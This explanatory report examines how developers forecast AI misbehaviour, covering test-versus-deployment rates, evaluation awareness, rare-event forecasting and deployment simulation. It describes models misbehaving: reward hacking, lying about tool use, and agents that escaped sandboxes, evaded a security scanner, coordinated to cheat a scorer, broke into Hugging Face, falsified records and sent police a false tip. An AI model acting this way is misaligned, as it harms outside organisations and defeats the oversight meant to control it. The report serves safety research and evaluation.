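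These surprises may be temporary, because once researchers have found an effect, they can explain it, test for it and expect it next time. This is largely true of emergent misalignment. After the work on insecure code, other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Researchers also disagreed about what would happen if a fixed amount of bad data covered more subjects, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* showed experimentally that misalignment increases. The forecasts by Chen and colleagues covered models and datasets not used to build the forecaster, so they are predictions rather than explanations after the event.

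Effects also carry over between models fairly often. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. A developer could learn something from a cheap trial on a small model. But the share was 84% for datasets whose effects AI reviewers had guessed correctly and 53% for those that no reviewer had guessed, so small trials are less reliable for effects that reviewers miss. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect even when the team trained the same model on them again.

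The GPT-4o episode supports the reply less. OpenAI explained the sycophancy afterwards, and its main remedy was to test finished models for it. Such a test can stop a bad release, but developers can't use it to predict what a new mixture of rewards will do. Google's case falls in between because earlier work had established the general pattern, but Google measured its size only after the run.

Both companies' problems arose in reinforcement learning, whereas all the forecasting studies described above used fine-tuning on small sets of examples, about 1,000 per dataset for Chen and colleagues and 150 for Ye and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has begun to address reinforcement learning with a formula for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could eventually let developers calculate effects like those attributed to GPT-4o's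 rewards before a training run.

All these methods also require someone to name the behaviour first. Persona vectors measure traits chosen by a researcher, and Chen and colleagues' forecaster covers 16 failures. An auditor checking for dishonesty might have caught the problem with Opus 4.7's business examples, but only with access to the training data, which regulators seldom have.

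## Estimating how often a model will misbehave after release

A test for sycophancy, like the one OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode, can show that a model sometimes flatters its users. The decision to release the model also depends on the misbehaviour rate, or how often it will do so in real use. Ordinary safety tests give poor estimates of this rate. Since 2025 researchers have developed methods that do better in some cases, though very rare behaviours remain hard to forecast.

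### Why safety tests give poor estimates

Most safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they were likely to cause trouble. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but people seldom send them in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives figures for both testing and ordinary use. One of OpenAI's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the test's prompts about graphic violence. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the same behaviour appeared in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, about 1,200 times less often.

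That ratio varies between behaviours and between models, so a developer cannot reliably estimate the rate in real use by dividing the test rate by 1,200. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero on the test, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. On extremist content, neither model gave an unsafe answer on the test, but the rate in real use rose more than fivefold.

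Tests also cover only the behaviours that somebody thought of. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's researchers call this calculator hacking and class it as a form of reward hacking. OpenAI was not tracking the behaviour when it released the model in November 2025.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

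| Measure | In tests | In real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, classes it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how someone is grading or overseeing it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The figures for mentioning an alignment test come only from tests of scheming and reward hacking. The other two rows also include tests of coding, mathematics and question answering. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

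Newer models are better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because the question raises the possibility of a test. Treating them this way assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

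Counting how often a model mentions being tested may miss much of its awareness of tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found that each one's activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of the test. The correlation between how test-like a prompt looked in the activations and whether the model mentioned testing was also weak, staying below 0.19.

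This could mean that models often recognise a test without mentioning it, or that the internal measure detects the style of a benchmark question rather than a belief about being tested. The second reading is hard to dismiss, because for most of the models a randomly chosen internal direction correlated with the answers at least as well as the measure did.

Anthropic's findings also suggest that models can suspect they are being tested without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in its model Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, researchers found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5,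 a smaller model, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

Developers can't easily correct for this because they don't know which way it biases the results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or, as Li and colleagues point out, worse, if it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

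### What a test without failures can rule out

Even if a developer avoids all these problems by checking the model's replies in a random sample of real conversations, the sample size limits what the developer can learn. If the true misbehaviour rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A developer who finds no cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

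| Conversations checked, with no cases found | Highest rate still plausible | Cases that rate would cause in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send language models billions of queries a day, so a test can miss behaviour that will occur many times after release. Tens of thousands of needless requests for confirmation would do little damage, but even one set of usable instructions for a chemical weapon might lead to disaster.

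The table's figures also hold only if whoever checks the conversations catches every failure. If they catch only half, each plausible rate doubles. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn from queries that a model handled safely. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.000001 will both probably look safe if a tester tries each once, but the first is 1,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

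Their aim is to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among the many that users will send, using a much smaller test set. They estimate p for each test query and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.001 gives −1.93 and 0.5 gives 0.37. Higher scores mean riskier queries.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes. For many kinds of data, the share of cases above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line:

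log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They expect the worst of n queries to have roughly the score Q(n) that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Putting S = 1/n into the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and so:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The sign affects the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.001. This tenfold increase in queries raises the score by 0.288, from −2.220 to −1.933. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 is two more tenfold increases, so the forecast score is −1.933 + 0.575, or about −1.357. Converting back gives p = e^(−e^1.357), or about 0.02. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about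 one time in fifty, although no query in the test set did so more than once in a thousand attempts.

In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. The printed formula gives p = 0.97 for the worst of 100 queries, instead of the example's starting value of 0.0001. This is presumably a misprint, since forecasts made with that formula would have been far off.

Sometimes the main concern is the combined risk from many queries rather than the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 people each send a query that has a 0.00001 probability of producing a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 63%, even though each query looks safe on its own. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the fitted line to forecast this combined risk.

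### How well the near-miss method works

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used another model to generate up to 100,000 queries for each topic, fitted the line on a small sample and compared the forecast with the result for the worst query in a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

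Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A safety forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these results concern the probability that a model will produce one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, because that is easy to compute. But a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended to 10,000 queries at most.

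When harmful replies are rare, measuring their probability takes a very large number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by altering its activations. They then weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a case. Their estimates were as good as those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

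The biggest assumption Jones and colleagues make in their forecasts is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries. They designed their experiments so that this was true, but real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model.

Even innocent changes in a question's wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The open model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million attempts, but it gave one to a paraphrase of that question 19% of the time. A forecast based on one set of phrasings may therefore be useless for another. When Angell and colleagues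 mixed all the paraphrases and used 30% of them to forecast the worst cases among the rest, the forecasts were accurate because both groups came from the same pool.

Outsiders can estimate the probability of some rare behaviours without access to a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies that are far too long or repetitive, using as few as 200 queries. The method generates prompts from random numbers and moves step by step towards those that produce worse replies, keeping track of how rare each step is. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models, but they describe this artificial set of prompts and, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge, don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

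### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids artificial prompts altogether. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user and delete everything that follows.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
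3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each behaviour, count the cases and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the use of tools, and used GPT-5 to do the grading.

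Because the simulated conversations have real openings, the model has few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But in this check GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, whereas before a release the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began.

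That difference may matter. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The pattern persisted after they replaced the last several messages. The effect is probably smaller between two versions of GPT than between companies' models, but the 5.1% figure doesn't settle the question.

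### How accurate the simulated forecasts were

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. The simulation was most clearly successful at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

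These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content, where the test found no unsafe answers from any model and so gave no direction of change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 cases right and Challenging Prompts 16.

The forecast rates were also close to the real ones in most cases. Half of them were within a factor of 1.5, and across 60 forecasts the correlation between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always about a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation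 and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The natural baseline is to assume that a new model will misbehave at the same rates as the last one, since this takes a developer almost no work. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline, and the results did not support their prediction. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). This table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

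| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is an advantage because developers care most about large changes. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a false alarm such as the one for concealed uncertainty could delay a release needlessly.

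Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. The team registered its first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team could not have tuned the new forecasts to those rates, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March set. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

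The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage shrank when the researchers corrected a mistake in the estimates based on that test (p = 0.047). They don't regard the corrected result as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were.

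### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is the strongest evidence for the method, but also its worst failure. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, their automated audit detected the behaviour. If OpenAI had run the audit before release, it would have known about calculator hacking before users encountered it. However, this is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

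The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but the rate more than tripled.

To find out why such errors occur, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The simulated rates should match the real ones because the model and the traffic are the same, so any gap is an environment error, caused by differences between the simulation and the real product. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. A difference between the two sets of results is a traffic error, caused by changes in what people ask.

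Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, arose mainly because the test environment differed from the product's. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineering faults are easier to correct than errors caused by changes in users' habits.

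The traffic error may be small partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were versions of the same product, released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work on a model with quite new abilities. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations would be better.

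Some misbehaviour is also hard to see in a single reply. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a user who made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The model wrote code that removed entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. A simulation that stops after one reply would not include the complaint. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials measured known categories of misbehaviour.

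The grading also has a weakness, because for several categories the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. For example, it counts a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, as a model stopped writing down its shortcuts when Google misapplied a penalty, the measured rate would fall even if the model misled people just as often.

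Agents that use tools are harder still to simulate, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 of the company's internal coding sessions. Another model was then asked to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with only 11.6% when the simulating model had neither the code nor the records.

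### Replaying public conversations

OpenAI's researchers tested whether outsiders could use the method without a developer's private data by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better in a given category.

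This is a surprisingly good result for conversations that are two or three years old, and it doesn't depend entirely on seeing the model's reasoning. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the grading without the reasoning, as an outsider would have to, and the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. However, forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

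Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the public conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a set of invented high-stakes scenarios from Anthropic, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. A regulator could therefore probably use public conversations to compare companies' models. Turning such a ranking into a rate of harm is more doubtful, because only OpenAI has compared these forecasts with private data, and only for its own models.

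Most of the public conversations are short chats, many with only one or two user messages. For the six categories most tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest.

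## What developers failed to foresee in autonomous agents

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computer systems in ways the companies had neither asked for nor expected. These incidents are a useful test of how well developers can predict what their agents will do, because the companies have since published much of what they knew beforehand.

### Why agents are harder to predict than chat models

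An agent takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action, often before anyone has checked the last one, whereas a person decides what to do with a chat model's reply. A long task can involve thousands of choices by the agent. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a harmful choice at each step, the chance that it makes at least one over 1,000 steps is 9.5%.

In practice, the chance changes from step to step. An agent that can't finish a task in the usual way may try unusual methods, so unlikely choices become more likely the longer it is stuck. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

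A series of actions can also be harmful even when each action looks acceptable. In one case, OpenAI's long-running model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it obtained them through steps the scanner did not recognise.

The developer also has to predict what the agent will do with every website, file and program it meets, some of which have flaws that nobody has found yet. Prediction is harder still when agents can communicate, because one agent may discover a way past a restriction and tell the rest. A calculation that treats the agents as independent will then greatly underestimate how many of them get past it.

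### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI let some of its staff use the long-running model under monitoring, and they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. No earlier model had worked for so long, so a simulated deployment would have had few comparable sessions to replay.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then published the result on GitHub.

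Earlier models had given up on publishing, which could have looked like obedience. According to OpenAI, they gave up because they were less persistent and did not find a weakness. If a weaker model behaves well only because it can't misbehave, its behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger model will behave.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Because the replay covered only known failures, it can't show how many unknown ones remain.

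On July 20, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. That statement did not cover the company's cybersecurity evaluations. The same day, OpenAI's security staff found evidence that agents in one of those evaluations had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The research model did most of what followed. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from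 one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

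OpenAI's technical report shows that people had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
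| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had taken control of an internal software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test that day and linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

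The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, nine days before OpenAI linked that activity to them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the company's technical report says only that they "could have". "Should have" seems right for June 27, when responders already knew about the message board and which test the agents came from.

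Other signs went unnoticed because nobody was looking for them. When OpenAI later searched the research model's written reasoning from training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. OpenAI had monitors for this kind of reasoning but had not run them on the cybersecurity tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this doesn't show what the earlier ones would have caught.

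Even the agents' purpose was hard to guess. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They were not mainly looking for answers, because within four hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. They had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. A forecaster who knew how OpenAI scored the test, and assumed that agents do whatever raises their score, would have expected them to stop after the first few hours.

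Task difficulty was a better guide. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also took part more often. Developers could use both facts to identify risky tests in future, but OpenAI discovered them only afterwards.

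The model's behaviour also depended on its set-up. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A developer who had tested only the finished product might have seen nothing wrong. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording of the task contributed.

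### OpenAI's second training pause

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it tightened security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Agents searching federal government websites had gathered and distributed information in ways that went beyond what people had asked them to do. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

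Some of these incidents may have happened before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, so they are weak evidence of whether the new ones work. They suggest, however, that OpenAI was slow to recognise or disclose such behaviour. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also said it expected to have to pause again as other issues emerged, but it could not say what those issues would be.

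### Anthropic's agents on real websites

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic on September 9, 2026, described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic made the testable prediction that such behaviour was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

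A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and worked around data access restrictions. The Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR notes in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, such as web searches and scientific analysis.

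Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins, and a few cases can't refute a claim that something is unlikely. The September prediction may still be right about serious attacks. But Claude evidently would work around a restriction even when nobody had told it to attack anything. Anthropic calls this tendency "persistence" and says it explains most of the cases.

A list of forbidden actions can fail if its writers don't foresee every way a model might do harm. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or sign in to accounts, give personal details, buy anything or send anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms,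 and the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

The false tip from Anthropic's Claude was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the incidents, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

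Even finding past incidents is difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

Some of the behaviour that surprised developers was common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 20 runs would have a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A small test would therefore have been enough to reveal it, provided that somebody ran it under the same conditions and checked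 what the model did outside the exercise.

### Predicting a kind of behaviour or a particular incident

On one reading, these incidents show that developers cannot foresee what agents will do. The mistakes of Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, support this reading. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had wrong when she began, including how many agents took part, what they were trying to get from Hugging Face, and how readily they would risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She calls the incident "far more severe than I expected". OpenAI describes it as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models faced impossible tasks and were led astray by messages from other agents.

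On the other reading, researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour for years, and only the particular incident and its date were a surprise. OpenAI traces the agents' cheating back to its work a decade ago on a boat-racing game, in which a program kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Anthropic warned in an April 2026 risk report that a model with access to an organisation's systems might exploit or tamper with them. It had also run staged tests in which models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander recalls that sceptics used to dismiss predictions about AI as requiring "magical" amounts of money and computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means.

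The second reading is right about the kind of behaviour. OpenAI's claim that the incident was a rare coincidence is not very convincing, because the company knew or could have known about each factor. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent, and its staff had seen the message board in May. OpenAI's investigation also found that agents in unrelated research had used leaked Hugging Face credentials that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

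But the earlier warnings gave no date or probability, and none of those cited here described a thousand agents working together to fool a scorer. People also tend to remember the warnings that came true. A prediction that AI systems will sometimes act against instructions is so broad that almost any incident would confirm it.

A prediction of this sort helps prevent incidents when one safeguard works against many variations. An engineer in an earthquake zone can strengthen a building without knowing when the next earthquake will come. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic doesn't have to guess which task will provoke an attempt, although the classifier still has to recognise it.

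Foreseeing a general risk is less useful when the safeguard against it depends on details. OpenAI had foreseen that agents might try to reach the internet and had built controls to stop them. The agents got past those controls by combining previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

Knowing what kind of behaviour to expect should also make people take a warning more seriously. By June 27, OpenAI's staff had seen an example of the behaviour and no longer needed a forecast. Stopping the test would have meant losing some time and some results. The scale of the July attack was probably unforeseeable, but OpenAI could have prevented much of it by acting on what its staff had seen.

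In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She also worries that future agents will hide their activity better. About 7% of the transcripts her team studied contained entries that disguised what an agent had done. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see, but Cotra says that the agents altered the investigators' own records in places. If agents learn to falsify records well, developers will find it much harder to reconstruct incidents.

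### Who bears the cost of finding out

OpenAI staff found problems with the long-running model that tests had missed. OpenAI says that improving the model's performance on new tests based on those problems made it safer in later use. It concludes that a developer cannot use a fixed set of tests to anticipate every behaviour, and so should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause.

This is a good argument when the developer is the one harmed by the failures, but in the Hugging Face case outsiders were harmed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and notified law enforcement. It announced the attack five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and used an account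 belonging to a customer of another service. None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. Even the long-running model's unauthorised post affected outsiders, since other contestants had used the result in their own entries before OpenAI could withdraw it.

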